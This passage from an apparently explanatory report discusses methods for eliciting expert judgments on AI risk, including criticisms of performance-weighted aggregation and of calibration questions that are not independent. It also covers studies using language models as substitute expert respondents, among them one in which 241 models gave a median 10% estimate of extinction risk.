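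However, these comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which can make the weights look better than they are. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis (2022)* makes this criticism of a similar comparison across 45 studies. Aspinall and colleagues cite other work in which the weights also did better on new questions, though Cooke has an interest in the method. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights beat equal weights on new questions, but adding the best-scoring minimum removed most or all of the advantage.

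Equal weighting is also simpler. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF (2020)* cites the argument that any set of weights is itself uncertain, a problem equal weights avoid.

Calleo identifies another weakness, which could be serious for AI. The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions are all about AI benchmarks, one unexpected advance could push all ten answers above an expert's ranges, and the expert would look wrong ten times. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

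Calleo's list of typical applications includes melting ice sheets, volcanoes and foodborne disease, but not AI risk. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* applies the model to a risk that resembles AI-enabled attacks in one respect, since bacteria also adapt to people's defences. A panel on AI-enabled fraud could use next year's complaint and breach figures as calibration questions, but no such questions exist for extinction.

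### Language models as substitute respondents

Experts are hard to recruit (nine of the 43 SaferAI invited accepted), so some researchers have asked language models instead. Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts and relied on its estimates for the eight attack models that the human panel didn't cover.

In a comparison on ransomware, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. It also sometimes predicted that an AI system able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less, even though the instructions specified that the system could solve all the easier tasks too. The humans and the model had seen the same starting values, which makes the close match on probabilities less impressive.

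*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether language models could answer in place of security staff. In one test, six models imitated six real professionals, using details such as their job and industry. The humans often disagreed with each other, while the models tended to give moderate answers that sounded like standard advice. In another test, the models tried to reproduce the results of SANS surveys from 2017 to 2025. Their answers matched the real results poorly in every year and didn't follow the changes in what practitioners reported.

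Six professionals are too few to support firm conclusions, and most of the models dated from around 2024, so current ones might do better. But a substitute that misses changes over time would be little help in detecting an emerging risk. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend language models for trying out a questionnaire and suggesting ideas to test, but not for replacing experts.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers that 241 language models gave in November to one of the extinction questions from the 2023 researcher survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

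The models' agreement makes 10% look far better established than it is. Companies train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes news stories about the researcher survey, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgments, so 241 models are much weaker evidence than 241 independent experts would be.

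Anyone who cites the models' 10% as support for the researchers' 5% may therefore be counting the researchers' opinions twice. The companies' training choices could also push many models in the same direction, whatever the evidence. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and Kauk considers whether these estimates might reflect information about the models' own abilities. Such models could also be better at reproducing what people have written. One test would be to train a model without any published estimates of the risk and see whether its estimate is still about 10%.
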